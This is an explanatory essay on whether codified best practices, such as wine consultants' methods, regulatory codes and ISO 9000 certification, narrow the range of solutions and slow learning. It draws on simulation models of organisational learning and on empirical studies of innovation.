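# Does codified best practice narrow solutions and reduce adaptability?

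## What is codified best practice, and what is it accused of?

Codified best practice is a method that somebody has written down and recommended as superior, and that others follow because a consultant advises it, an auditor expects it or a law requires it. Hospitals, food processors, banks and government departments work under such codes, and AI developers have begun to write their own. Supporters value these codes because they spread methods that work, but critics say they narrow the range of methods in use and leave organisations less able to adapt when conditions change.

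In Bordeaux, for example, many wineries follow the advice of consultants who recommend micro-oxygenation, which means injecting controlled doses of oxygen into the wine while it ferments. The oxygen softens the tannins, so the wine needs less storage and is easier to drink young. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Best Practices Often Fall Short*, most vintners who adopt the technique make better wine, but their wines also start to taste more alike.

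The essay gives no tasting data for its claim about similarity, and BKWine's *The real job of a wine consultant in Bordeaux, with Stéphane Courrèges* rejects the claim, while agreeing that consultants have brought more good wines and fewer poor ones. Barthelemy (2017) measured quality instead. *The Impact of Technical Consultants on the Quality of their Clients' Products* found that consultants raised their clients' quality relative to other wineries and made it less extreme. Both very bad and very good results became less likely, as his summary for managers, *Should firms hire consultants to boost their performance?*, explains. The data cover 311 wineries over ten years and are described in *Does It Pay to Hire Consultants?* (Barthelemy, 2017). Tasting scores cannot settle whether the wines taste alike, since two quite different wines can earn the same score. Even on quality, a buyer of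 cheap claret and an owner hoping for a legendary vintage could disagree about whether the consultants had done any good.

### How a practice becomes a code

The term "best practice" grew out of benchmarking, which manufacturers took up in the 1970s and 1980s to learn how they compared with competitors and why some firms did better. *Are Best Practices Really Best?* (Druery, McCormack and Murphy, 2013) quotes a dictionary that defines a best practice as "a practice that has been shown to produce superior performance". To meet that definition, someone has to compare the practice with its alternatives and show that the practice, rather than something else about the organisation, made the difference.

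People often skip that step. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a best-selling author who attributed the creativity of companies such as Pixar to centrally placed restrooms, where staff from different departments would run into one another. Many analysts give more credit to a culture in which Pixar's employees get candid comments on unfinished work. In libraries, Druery and colleagues reviewed 113 papers on best practice and found that 83% never defined the term. Only 14% rested on qualitative or quantitative research alone, and about as many rested on opinion alone. Some authors surveyed what libraries commonly did and called it best practice. The review covers only one profession, and a practice with poor evidence behind it may still work, but the label is weak evidence that it does.

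Thornton (2019), in *The misleading allure of 'best practice'*, describes the appeal of best practice as a belief that ways of working can be "identified, codified, transferred and embedded". Writing a method down lets strangers use it, but tends to lose what the first users knew about when it works. *Rethinking the Practice of Best Practices*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, makes this complaint about guides for local government, which are written for broad audiences and do a poor job of specifying which communities should adopt which approach. Local officials in California said they phoned trusted colleagues instead.

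Methods then spread by several routes. Consultants carry them from client to client. Governments borrow policies, a process Alderman (2025) discusses in *Benchmarking*, in which sharing knowledge about a policy leads to transferring it. Auditors add some pressure. Thornton notes that Britain's National Audit Office frequently recommends best practice to government in fields such as contract management. Legislators may eventually turn a method into law.

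A code can therefore bind its users to very different degrees. An organisation is free to ignore advice. If it departs from an expected norm, it faces no direct legal penalty but may have to answer to auditors, insurers or customers. If the code is a legal duty, it has to comply. Advice can also come to work much like a duty without anyone deciding that it should. The psychologist Gary Klein, quoted by the evaluation researcher Michael Quinn Patton in BetterEvaluation's *Impact Evaluation*, warns of this in medicine. If hospitals and insurers mandate an evidence-based protocol, and a doctor who departs from it risks a lawsuit whenever a patient does badly, doctors will become reluctant to try other treatments.

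Codes differ as well in what they fix. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) sorts rules by the stage of an organisation's work at which they intervene:

- A prescriptive rule (the article's term is "technology-based") intervenes when the organisation acts, and names the technology or the steps to use.
- A performance-based rule intervenes at the output. It sets the result to reach and leaves the method open.
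- A management-based rule intervenes at the planning stage, and requires the organisation to write, follow and review its own plan for controlling a risk.

American meat inspection illustrates the last of these. Inspectors had long examined carcasses by sight and smell, which detects microbes poorly. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry firms to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each firm charts its process, identifies the hazards at every stage, picks the points at which it can control them, sets a limit for each point, and writes down how it will monitor the limits and what it will do after a breach. The firm chooses the limits and the technology itself. The law requires it to have a working plan. Regulators also publish guides with examples of hazards and responses, but firms don't have to follow them.

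Writers on regulation use labels such as "prescriptive" and "performance-based" loosely. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a report by a committee of the US National Academies, points out ambiguities and inconsistencies in their use. A 2017 article with the same title in The Regulatory Review notes that management-based rules are sometimes mislabeled. This matters to the dispute over best practice because an objection to a rule that specifies one technology may not apply to a rule that only requires a plan.

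### Five claims against codes

The complaint that codes make organisations rigid bundles together several claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One accusation is that codified practices fit local conditions badly. Warren Feek, who ran a network for people working in international development, argued in The Communication Initiative's *Best of Practices?* that a programme that works in a poor district of Cali, Colombia, may be bad practice in Blantyre, Malawi. This was a practitioner's judgement, and Feek gave no data for it. The evidence from business research is firmer. McDonald's is famous for granting franchise licences without exclusive territories, and many new franchisers copied the policy. Research cited in MIT Sloan Management Review found that such licences make a new franchiser more likely to fail, because prospective franchisees fear that another outlet of the same brand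 will open nearby. McDonald's could tolerate that reluctance because it had the resources to open its own outlets. In its early years, when it still needed franchisees to grow, it had offered exclusive territories too.

Critics also say that codes reduce experimentation. Organisation theorists distinguish exploration (trying new methods) from exploitation (refining and using known ones). A code is more or less designed to push its users towards exploitation, and James March's model of organisational learning formally describes the harm this can do. Feek (2007), in *Best of practices?*, argued that the criteria for best practice discourage diversity and local experiment in development work. *Management-Based Regulation* describes how this could happen in pollution control, where a firm that has to invest in a particular control technology may come to rely on it and neglect changes to its manufacturing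 process that would reduce its use of polluting chemicals.

Codes are also accused of allowing compliance in form only. It is much easier for an auditor to check that a document exists than to check that it changes anyone's behaviour, so an organisation can satisfy a code on paper and carry on as before. Development scholars call the institutional version isomorphic mimicry, which means adopting the outward form of a well-regarded institution without its function. Management-based rules seem particularly vulnerable to this, since *Management-Based Regulation* acknowledges that what counts as good management is ambiguous.

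The claim about correlated failure concerns a whole industry. In a monoculture, most firms use the same method and share its errors, so they may fail together rather than at different times. The Bordeaux study could not have detected this because it measured each winery's quality relative to the others. If a technique that nearly every winery used spoiled the wine, the relative scores would hardly change.

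Lastly, critics say that organisations revise codes too slowly, so codes stay in force after the evidence behind them is out of date. Snowden and Boone (2025), in *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, a reprint of a 2007 article, remark that "best practice is, by definition, past practice". They say problems start when managers discourage staff from departing from a process that has stopped working. Business writers sometimes confuse this criticism with a different one, made in MIT Sloan Management Review, that a practice loses value as it becomes popular. Its example is the West Coast offense, a style of play that brought the San Francisco 49ers several American football championships but gave them less of an edge once other teams had hired the coaches who knew it. This second criticism applies to practices meant to give an advantage over competitors, but not to a slaughterhouse hygiene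 rule, which works just as well when every other slaughterhouse adopts it.

### The case for codes

Defenders can cite the same wineries. Barthelemy found that the consultants' standard advice, which includes oak barrels, smaller yields and later harvests, helped most where the land was worst. But wineries with poor land also tend to earn less and so spend less on consultants. If that pattern holds more widely, voluntary codes will miss many of the organisations they would help most. This is a fair argument for making some practices compulsory as a minimum that people are free to exceed. Wine drinkers do lose out when there are fewer outstanding vintages, but the balance looks different in food safety, where the public gains little from an exceptionally clean plant and may suffer badly from a dirty one.

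Evidence from beyond wine also suggests that ordinary methods transfer. MIT Sloan Management Review, though sceptical, reports research on thousands of organisations in several countries. The research found that three standard management practices (setting targets, rewarding performance and monitoring what goes on) raised productivity, profitability and sales growth and made bankruptcy less likely. This counts against the strongest version of the claim about local fit, that nothing transfers.

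Codes also save organisations from repeating errors that others have made. Thornton, a critic of best practice in government, accepts that surgeons anywhere in the world can perform a heart operation using the same procedures with a similar chance of success. Steve Jobs, whom Barthelemy quotes as an opponent of hiring consultants, made one exception when Apple paid a firm to analyse the retail strategy of Gateway, another computer maker, so that Apple's shops would not repeat some of Gateway's mistakes.

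Codes also make results comparable. In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted a rule requiring firms that handle highly hazardous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures, certify those procedures every year and audit compliance every three years. *Management-Based Regulation* argues that firms which track processes and incidents systematically in this way are well placed to make changes that improve safety. Defenders can use this point to answer the charge about experimentation, because an organisation that does a job differently every time has no baseline against which to judge a new method.

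Some critics accept sharing methods but object to ranking them. By 2005 Feek's network, The Communication Initiative, had published over 35,000 pages of summarised practice and thinking, and it left readers to decide what suited their setting. Patton, in BetterEvaluation, would keep the evidence but call the practices "effective" or "promising" instead of "best". Without a ranking, however, each reader has to sort the methods, and a small clinic or a poor winery may lack the expertise to do so.

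### Does the answer depend on the problem?

An intermediate view is that codes suit only some problems. Its best-known version is the Cynefin framework, which Dave Snowden began to develop at IBM in 1999. Snowden and Boone use it to sort situations by how cause relates to effect.

In a clear problem, which their article calls "simple", everyone can see how cause and effect are related, and the right response is to categorise the case and apply best practice. In their example, an employee who receives a short loan payment looks up the terms of the loan and follows them. A complicated problem has one or possibly several right answers, but finding them takes expertise. For problems of this kind, such as searching for oil, they recommend "good practice", meaning a choice among several sound options after analysis. In a complex problem, people can see why things happened only afterwards, so managers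 should run experiments that are safe to fail and build on whatever works. In a fourth kind, the chaotic, they should act first and analyse later. The framework also includes a category for situations that nobody has yet classified.

In this scheme, the harm from a code often comes from applying it to the wrong kind of problem or keeping it after the problem has changed. Managers can oversimplify a complicated or complex problem and treat it as a clear one. Long success with a procedure can also make them complacent, so that they react too late when conditions change.

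But Cynefin is a sorting device, not a tested theory. Snowden and Boone support it mainly with examples. In one, they say the Plexus Institute got people to discuss solutions already working in their own organisations, and the resulting changes in behaviour lowered hospital-acquired infections by as much as 50%. Enthusiasts for doubtful best practices tend to offer the same kind of success story. The categories are also hard to apply in advance, because a manager who can understand a complex situation only in retrospect may not recognise it as complex at the time. Real tasks can also fall into more than one category. Thornton points out that even a heart operation depends partly on how well the clinical staff work as a team, which no surgical procedure determines.

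Scholars of regulation have reached a similar position. The National Academies concluded that people put too much emphasis on simplistic lists of the generic advantages and disadvantages of each type of rule. *Management-Based Regulation* says that requiring firms to make their own plans can work well when the firms differ a good deal from one another and when regulators find it hard to monitor results. A regulator that can easily measure results can require a particular result instead, and one that oversees near-identical firms loses less by prescribing a single method. Regulators can at least investigate both conditions before they write a rule, but there is no guarantee that they can work out a problem's place in Cynefin beforehand.

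## Why might following one recommended method slow learning?

Suppose two treatments for the same illness, A and B, succeed in 60% and 65% of cases, but nobody knows this, and doctors have tried each on only 20 patients. The gap between the two observed success rates has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, three times the true gap, so by the normal approximation A looks better about 37% of the time. If everyone adopts A as a result, nobody learns any more about B, and the mistake can last indefinitely. If some clinics keep using B until each treatment has 500 cases, the standard deviation shrinks to about three points, and the chance of picking the wrong treatment falls to about 5%.

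The clinics that keep using B take a risk, because B could have been the worse treatment. If its true success rate were 55%, the 480 extra cases would produce about 24 fewer successes than A would have. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how many later patients stand to benefit. Suppose that before anyone tried B, it was equally likely to be five points better or five points worse than A. After A has come out ahead on 20 cases each, B still has somewhat more than a one-in-three chance of being the better treatment, so using B for the extra cases loses about six successes on average. In return, later patients gain about 1.6 successes per 100 cases, compared with everyone settling on A. That gain makes up for the loss after about 400 later cases and reaches about 160 successes over 10,000 cases.

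But the clinics that do the testing get little of the benefit. A clinic that expects to treat 100 more patients would gain fewer than two successes from knowing the answer, and would lose about six on average if it did all the testing itself. It does better to copy A and hope that some other clinic goes on using B. If every clinic reasons this way, nobody tests B, and together they lose far more successes than any one of them saved. Clinics have this incentive even without a code, but a code can strengthen it by making departures riskier, as in Gary Klein's example of doctors who may be sued if they leave the protocol.

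### March's model of a shared code

The organisation theorist James March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation whose members adopt beliefs from a shared code, while the code changes to match the members who know most. The simulated reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each of 50 people holds a belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1 or a neutral 0. These beliefs start random, so on average people know nothing at first. The code also has an entry for each fact, and every entry starts at 0.

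Two things then happen in every period:

- People move towards the code. Wherever the code has a non-zero entry and a person disagrees with it, that person switches to the code's view with probability p1.
- The code moves towards the better informed. The program picks out the people who are right about more facts than the code is. If most of them disagree with the code about a fact, the entry may change to their view. The probability that it stays as it was is (1 − p2)^k, where k is the number in this group who disagree with the entry minus the number who don't.

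For example, if p2 is 0.1, the old entry has a 59% chance of surviving the period when those who disagree outnumber the rest by five, and a 12% chance when they outnumber the rest by 20.

Nobody in the model observes reality. Knowledge grows only because the code is updated to match people whose beliefs happen to be more accurate than its contents, and everyone else copies the code, errors included. Eventually, all 50 people hold the beliefs in the code. Learning then stops, even if some of those beliefs are false, because nobody is left who disagrees.

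In March's simulation, run 80 times for each setting, organisations ended up knowing more when people adopted the code slowly. They did best by far when slow adoption (a low p1) was combined with a code that changed quickly (a high p2). When people adopted the code fast, organisations ended up knowing less if the code also changed quickly. Adopting the code usually improves a person's knowledge at once, because the code is right more often than the average person. But the code can improve only where some well-informed person still disagrees with it. If people conform quickly, someone with a rare correct belief may replace it with the code's error before the code can be corrected.

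In March's model, the harm comes from how fast people conform to the code, though people often treat this result as an argument against codes. The code itself is useful because the 50 people learn from one another only through it. If p2 were zero, the code would stay neutral and nobody would learn anything.

Next, March divided the organisation into fast learners, with a p1 of 0.9, and slow learners, with a p1 of 0.1. An even mix, which has an average rate of 0.5, ended up with more knowledge than an organisation in which everyone learned at 0.5, and the same held for other averages. Slow learners keep unusual beliefs long enough for the good ones to enter the code, and fast learners then spread the improvements. Until everyone agrees, fast learners benefit from the slow ones, but not the other way round. March points out that nobody has an obvious personal reason to learn slowly while others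 learn fast, so an organisation that leaves the choice to its members may end up with too few slow learners. The clinics in the example above have the same problem.

Staff turnover can also preserve disagreement. In March's model, each person had a fixed probability of leaving in each period, and recruits with random beliefs replaced those who left. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, so turnover lowered average staff knowledge. But where people adopted the code quickly, moderate turnover improved the code, because a few recruits were right about things that everyone else had wrong. Where people adopted it slowly, turnover made the code worse, because many left before they had learned much.

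In the last variation, March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in every period, which comes to about three changes every five periods. Without turnover, the accuracy of the code rose at first and then fell until it was no better than chance. Once people's beliefs matched the code, the model had no way to correct either when the facts changed. When recruits replaced a tenth of the staff each period, the code stayed moderately accurate. This benefit depends on recruits who do not already hold the beliefs in the code, so a profession that tests every entrant on its current code would benefit less.

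The decline to pure chance depends on the model's assumption that nobody observes reality. A hospital would normally notice more patients dying if its protocol stopped working. The model fits better where results arrive late or bad outcomes are rare.

March's paper also contains a less famous model of competition. Learning and standardisation often make results more reliable as well as better on average, as the consultants in Bordeaux did for wine quality. Suppose organisations left to themselves score 100 on average with a standard deviation of 10, and a code raises the average to 103 but cuts the standard deviation to 7. If scores follow a normal distribution, the share of organisations scoring below 80 falls from 2.3% to about 0.05%, and the share scoring above 120 falls from 2.3% to about 0.8%. March showed that the loss of very high scores matters more as the number of competitors grows,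 because an organisation needs an exceptional result to come first among many. Lower variability helps when the aim is to avoid coming last.

### Can people share too much?

Philosophers of science have studied groups whose members see one another's results directly. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) starts with four medical researchers and two treatments, one well understood and the other new. The researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only two test the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it, each with a result that has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. If all four share their results and update by Bayes's rule, even the most optimistic researcher's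 estimate falls from 0.66 to 0.46, and nobody tests the new treatment again. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to just 0.56 or so, and she would have run another test.

For larger groups, Zollman used a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In each round, every simulated scientist uses the method they currently think is better, sees their neighbours' results, and updates their beliefs. Zollman compared three networks. In a cycle, each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one scientist also exchanges results with everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees all the results. The cycle found the better method most often and the complete network least often, although the complete network was by far the fastest when it succeeded.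 In a complete network, a run of bad luck reaches everyone at once, so they may all drop the better method together. In groups of six with only one scientist still using the new method, that scientist was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round in a dense network as in a sparse one.

Zollman's results suggest that the trouble lies in how densely people are connected, rather than in central authorities whose errors reach everyone. The complete network, in which everyone is linked to everyone else, has no centre, yet it did worse than the wheel, which has one. When he tested every possible network of six people, the share of possible links in use predicted failure, but how unequally the links were distributed did not.

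The group in Zollman's model can also make only one mistake, which is to settle on the familiar method when the new one is better. If the familiar method is better, the group always ends up with it, because the people who try the new method collect the evidence against it. A code that recommends the familiar method therefore produces no data about the alternative, while a code that recommends an unfamiliar method would produce data that could show it to be worse, provided that people already know how well the old method works.

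Zollman later found a second way to preserve variety. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), scientists who began with extreme beliefs also kept working on different theories for longer. But when he combined extreme beliefs with limited communication, the group never reached agreement. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) stress that a community loses years if it is slow to agree on a successful theory that already exists.

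David Lazer and Allan Friedman reached a similar result in 2007 for a different kind of task, in which people try to improve a complicated solution step by step and can copy better solutions from others. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports that in their study, simulated people who could see only their near neighbours did better in the long run than those who could see everyone. A fairly good solution spreads quickly through a fully connected group, and people abandon rougher ideas that might have turned into something better.

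Learning can also suffer when groups have too little contact. Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, rebuilt March's model without a central code. They placed 280 simulated people in small groups, where each learned from better-performing contacts, and varied the share of links that ran between groups. The organisation learned most when about 10% of links ran between groups. A higher share made learning faster but left people knowing less in the end. Nearly isolated groups learned slowest and finished with the least knowledge. So although the model was built to show the value of variety, it also supports the argument for best practice that good methods need to spread.

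### How narrow is the effect?

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) and found that the ordering of his three networks often disappears. Zollman had thought the ordering would hold whatever the gap between the two methods. His simulations compared a method that worked 50% of the time with one that worked 50.1% of the time. In their runs with ten scientists who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was less than two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and zero from 52.5% upwards.

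Ten scientists can produce 10,000 observations of the new method in a single round, which is enough to measure its success rate with a standard error of about half a percentage point. They would very likely detect a gap of 2.5 percentage points, but could easily miss a gap of 0.1.

Keeping people apart made larger groups only slightly more accurate and much slower. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original gap, the complete network settled on the better method in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle did so in 100% of runs but took an average of 1,977 rounds. For most purposes, removing an error rate of less than 1% would not justify waiting about a hundred times longer.

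Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in these simulations, though, and it grew when scientists collected less data per round. So it could matter for real problems with few cases, small differences or few people studying them. The two clinics' treatments are like this, since the clinics can learn very little from 20 cases each, even about a five-point gap. Many safety measures are also like this. If one procedure causes a fatal accident once in 1,000 uses and another once in 2,000, a site could run each 1,000 times and still not know which is safer.

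Even here, hiding data is an odd remedy, because it gives people less information when they already have too little. Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have some people keep testing the method that looks worse, or have the community demand more data before it accepts or rejects a method. Simulations by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman support the first remedy. When their simulated scientists often tried the option that looked worse, full communication did better than limited communication. For codes, the worry is therefore less about sharing knowledge than about somebody telling everyone to stop trying anything else.

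### What happens with real people?

Experiments with people have given conflicting results. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem and shared information through different networks. Groups in the networks that spread information fastest did best, contrary to Lazer and Friedman's simulation.

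Brackbill and Centola (2020) found the opposite in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*. They recruited 180 data scientists to compete at building predictive models. In one task, participants forecast a large company's weekly sales by choosing among 14 variables, which allows 16,384 combinations. In each of 15 rounds, a participant either added or removed one variable or copied someone else's whole model. One group in each pair could see the top solutions from everyone, while the other could see only those of four neighbours.

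After the first round, the fully connected groups were 69% better on average, because 64% of their members had immediately copied the best solution. By the end, the other group was ahead in all eight trials, on both its best solution and its average. In four trials it found the best possible solution, which the fully connected groups never found. Members of both kinds of group explored equally often, but in the connected groups most people were making small changes to the same model, so the same amount of effort tested a narrower range of solutions. On this evidence, a profession could spend as much on research as before and still narrow its range of solutions, if all the research consists of small improvements to the recommended method.

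The experiment's design included some of the conditions that produce this outcome. Whenever a participant tried something that scored worse, the software restored the previous model, so nobody could accept a temporary loss to reach something better. Brackbill and Centola chose this design to represent settings where people face strong pressure to keep improving, and they cite fields with well-established best practices as an example. They acknowledge that studies that relaxed such conditions have had conflicting results. Their work therefore shows what happens when people cannot accept a setback, but it does not establish that codes prevent people from accepting one.

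How people copy matters too. Barkoczi and Galesic reproduced both sides of the disagreement in one simulation by changing the copying rule. Well-connected groups did better when members followed the most common solution, and less connected groups did better when members copied the best performer, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* New ideas spread more slowly when people follow the majority, because several people have to hold an idea before anyone else adopts it.

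People may also combine their ideas instead of copying them. In the simulations of *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), groups that only copied often did worse than people working alone, while groups that mainly collaborated did best when all members were in contact with each other. Groups that collaborated first and copied later got the benefits of both. A guideline committee that debates several methods before recommending one is at least trying to do this, although we can't learn from the models whether committees combine ideas or just approve the most popular one.

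An experiment that Lazer describes on his research page, *collective cognition*, more closely resembles the use of a code. When the researchers stored participants' best solutions for them to reload and modify later, average performance rose but exploration fell, much as it did when participants always saw one another's work. Other groups in the experiment saw each other's solutions only every third round. According to Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, people in those groups still searched on their own but also copied a good strategy when somebody found one.

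### The case for sticking with what works

In the models so far, the main danger is giving up too early on a good alternative. An organisation can also give up too early on the good method it already has. *Cautious Exploitation*, a simulation study in *Organization Science*, is about this second error. In the simulation, an organisation has 100 options with different success rates and 100 periods in which to use them. It starts by rating every option at 0.5. After each success it moves its rating of the option it used towards 1, and after each failure towards 0. The learning rate is the fraction of the remaining distance that the rating moves. One failure therefore lowers a rating of 0.5 to 0.45 if the learning rate is 0.1, and to 0 if the learning rate is 1.

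The best policy was to learn slowly and always use the highest-rated option. An organisation that did this earned about 21% less than it would have with perfect knowledge, compared with about 44% less for one that learned slowly but often tried lower-rated options. The cautious organisation sampled only seven or eight of the 100 options and missed the very best ones, but it kept a good option once it had found one. The exploratory organisation sampled about 60 and usually found an excellent option, but abandoned it almost at once. In the last period, only about 5% of exploratory organisations that had been using an option in the top tenth were still using it.

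This result lends some support to codes, since a code that changes slowly could stop an organisation from dropping a sound procedure after one bad month. According to the paper, however, deliberate exploration is still necessary when a single trial shows how good an option is, and somewhat faster learning works better when success rates drift over time.

The cautious organisation in the simulation also switches methods as soon as it rates another option above its current one, without needing approval, which an organisation bound by a prescriptive rule can't do however much evidence it gathers. The simulation models one organisation learning from its own results, so it doesn't cover the loss that arises when thousands of organisations all wait for someone else to test the alternative.

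### What do the models leave out?

Most of these models assume that a method works equally well everywhere. If B suits rural clinics and A suits city hospitals, looking for a single best method is a mistake, and all the simulations leave out the value of variety. This omission makes codes look better than they are. The models also make dissent look more useful than it is, because March's nonconformists hold random beliefs, some of which turn out to be right, and Zollman's scientists all do their honest best. In real workplaces, some of the people who ignore a procedure are cutting corners. Others learn little from their results and may bear the harm.

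The models also simplify what a code contains. A simulated person who copies a solution copies all of it, but a real code may fix two steps out of 20 and leave the others open, and a management-based rule may fix hardly any. March's program also identifies exactly which people are better informed than the code, even though nobody in the organisation can see reality. Real committees have to guess, and may listen to whoever is most senior.

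The most important thing missing from March's and Zollman's models is probably timing. Neither includes a body that decides when the evidence is good enough to tell everyone else to stop looking. A committee could wait for 500 cases before recommending A or B, and its code would then spread a well-tested answer, so the 37% chance of error would not arise. It could also recommend one after 20 cases and rule out the other.

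Rosenstock and colleagues suggest treating such models as accounts of what could happen, which give researchers a reason to look for the effect in real communities. That seems right. The models make a good case that a group can get stuck with a worse practice if all its members adopt it quickly on thin evidence, and that each member may have good reason to go along. Researchers would need to measure how often this happens, for instance in firms that adopted the ISO 9000 quality standards.

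## Do firms that standardise their processes innovate less?

ISO 9000 is a family of quality standards that the International Organization for Standardization introduced in 1987. To get a certificate, a firm has to write down how it works and satisfy an outside auditor that it works that way. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, gives the rule as "Document what you do and do what you document." Auditors certify firms against one standard in the family, ISO 9001. *ISO 9001 and product innovation* (Manders, de Vries and Blind, 2016) reports that more than a million organisations in 187 countries have adopted it.

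The standard works much like a management-based rule, since the firm writes its own procedures and the auditor checks that staff follow them. Two certified rivals can therefore make paint, for example, by quite different methods. If certification reduces variety, it probably does so inside each firm, by tying people to what the firm already knows how to do.

ISO 9000 is one of several process management programmes, in which a firm maps the steps in a process, removes the wasteful ones and holds its staff to the streamlined version. Benner and Tushman (2015), in *Reflections on the 2013 Decade Award*, argue that this makes routines more stable and less varied, which helps people improve existing products but hinders the development of new kinds of product. Less variation is usually the goal in manufacturing, but firms that succeeded with process management there went on to apply it to product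 development, where they may need variation.

Measurement could also lead a firm to favour familiar work. Suppose a film manufacturer in 1990 can fund either a slightly more sensitive film or an electronic sensor that has no customers yet. Only the film team can promise a result by a certain date and show that it delivered, so the sensor team will look worse in any review that rewards measured progress. Mary Benner, a management scholar who did much of this research, gave Knowledge at Wharton a similar example about patents. A firm that applies process management to patenting may judge its success by the number of applications, and end up with more patents that are each less important.

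### Twenty years of paint and photography

Benner and Michael Tushman tested the idea in *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), which covers 1980 to 1999. Roper (2018) reports in *Innovation and Quality Management* that the sample was 115 US firms. Benner and Tushman chose two industries under different pressures. Photography was moving from chemical film to digital technology, while paint makers were mostly trying to cut costs and use less solvent.

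They compared each firm's ISO 9000 certifications with its patents, and sorted the patents by how much each built on knowledge the firm had used in earlier patents. Patents that drew mostly on such knowledge counted as exploitative, and those based entirely on knowledge new to the firm were the most exploratory.

As photography firms gained certifications, they took out significantly fewer of these entirely new patents. Paint firms showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Photography firms also produced fewer moderately new patents. Knowledge at Wharton reports that patents relying on the firm's earlier knowledge for up to nearly 40% of their content gave way to patents that relied on it for 80% or more.

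The size of the effect is less clear. Roper puts the rise in exploitative innovations at 2–3% and gives no figure for the fall in exploratory ones. He also lists the study's measure of ISO 9000 as binary (a firm either had a certificate or didn't), whereas Knowledge at Wharton describes a count of certifications. If 2–3% is the whole difference between certified and uncertified firms, a firm with 50 exploitative patents a year would gain one or two. If it is the rise for each further certificate, a firm with ten certificates could see an increase of 20–30% or more.

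Benner's later study, *Dynamic or static capabilities?* (2009), looked at new products rather than patents, because patents don't show whether a firm was slow to bring new technology to market. She followed the photography industry for about a decade as it moved from film to digital, and compared incumbents (firms already established in film) with firms that entered from elsewhere. Firms that made more use of ISO 9000 practices responded less to new generations of digital technology, and the effect was greater for incumbents.

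This fits the explanation that process management ties a firm to its existing knowledge. A film company's routines dealt with chemistry, so following them more closely would do little to improve its digital cameras. An electronics firm entering photography was less tied to knowledge of film chemistry.

### Did certification cause the decline?

These firms were not certified at random. A film company that decides to compete on price, for example, might seek certification and cut long-range research in the same year. Certification would then appear to have reduced exploration, when the actual cause was the change of strategy. Following the same firms over time helps to rule out permanent differences between them, such as one firm always having had a better laboratory, but it doesn't rule out other changes that happen at the same time as certification.

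This problem is worse in photography, because ISO 9000 spread through the industry in the 1990s just as digital technology was advancing. Benner points out that managers facing technological change may adopt process management in response to uncertainty. A company might then seek certification because it is already falling behind, and established film companies had the most reason to worry.

But some firms probably adopted these programmes for reasons that had little to do with their research. Benner and Tushman mention pressure from government agencies and large purchasing organisations. A supplier that gets certified to keep a contract hasn't necessarily lost interest in new technology. Comparing suppliers whose customers demanded a certificate with similar suppliers whose customers didn't would be a stronger test than either photography study.

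Patents are also an imperfect measure of exploration. A film company's first patent on a digital sensor would count as new even if an electronics firm had worked on sensors for years. That is reasonable for measuring whether a firm can move into unfamiliar fields, but less so for measuring who invents things. Firms also don't patent everything they try, and some patents never lead to a product. The 2009 study is valuable because it found a similar pattern in products.

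A firm that files fewer exploratory patents hasn't necessarily made a mistake. A paint company that needs a cheaper, less toxic version of its current paint may do well to concentrate on what it knows. The argument that exploring less hurts firms is stronger in photography, where the old technology was becoming obsolete. Benner and Tushman speculated in 2002 that attachment to film expertise might help explain why Kodak and Polaroid were slow to respond to digital photography, but their statistics can't establish that for either company.

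Their later examples have the same limitation. Motorola invented Six Sigma, a process management programme that aims for about three defects per million, and then struggled to follow up its successful RAZR mobile phone. But Apple's iPhone hurt many phone makers, whether or not they used Six Sigma. At 3M, chief executive George Buckley blamed some of the company's trouble with innovation on the Six Sigma programme his predecessor had introduced. Benner and Tushman acknowledge that they cannot make causal claims about such cases.

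### Why do surveys find the opposite?

Much of the other research links quality management to more innovation. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between quality management and innovation* (El Manzani, El Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) combined 31 studies of small and medium-sized firms, published between 2008 and 2022, and found a significant positive correlation. The correlation held for quality management systems and for total quality management, a broader approach in which everyone in a firm is expected to work on continuous improvement. It also held for several kinds of innovation, including technological and environmental innovation.

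The studies of ISO 9000 alone agree less. Manders and colleagues call the findings on ISO 9001 and product innovation "partly contradictory", and Roper's review shows how far apart they are:

- In France, researchers compared certified manufacturers with uncertified ones that resembled them, using a sample of 1,146 firms. Certification went with increases of 2–13% in measures of product innovation and about 10% in process change.
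- Among 220 Australian companies, certification went with better process innovation but worse product innovation.
- A survey of 1,200 Irish manufacturers found some disruption soon after certification and no longer-term benefit. The outcome was the share of sales that came from innovative products. Roper, who co-wrote this study, describes the effects as weak.

The French comparison is better than a simple correlation because it accounts for some of the differences between firms that seek certification and firms that don't. But researchers can match firms only on what they have recorded. If energetic managers both seek certificates and launch products, and the data don't measure their energy, the comparison will overstate the effect of certification on product launches.

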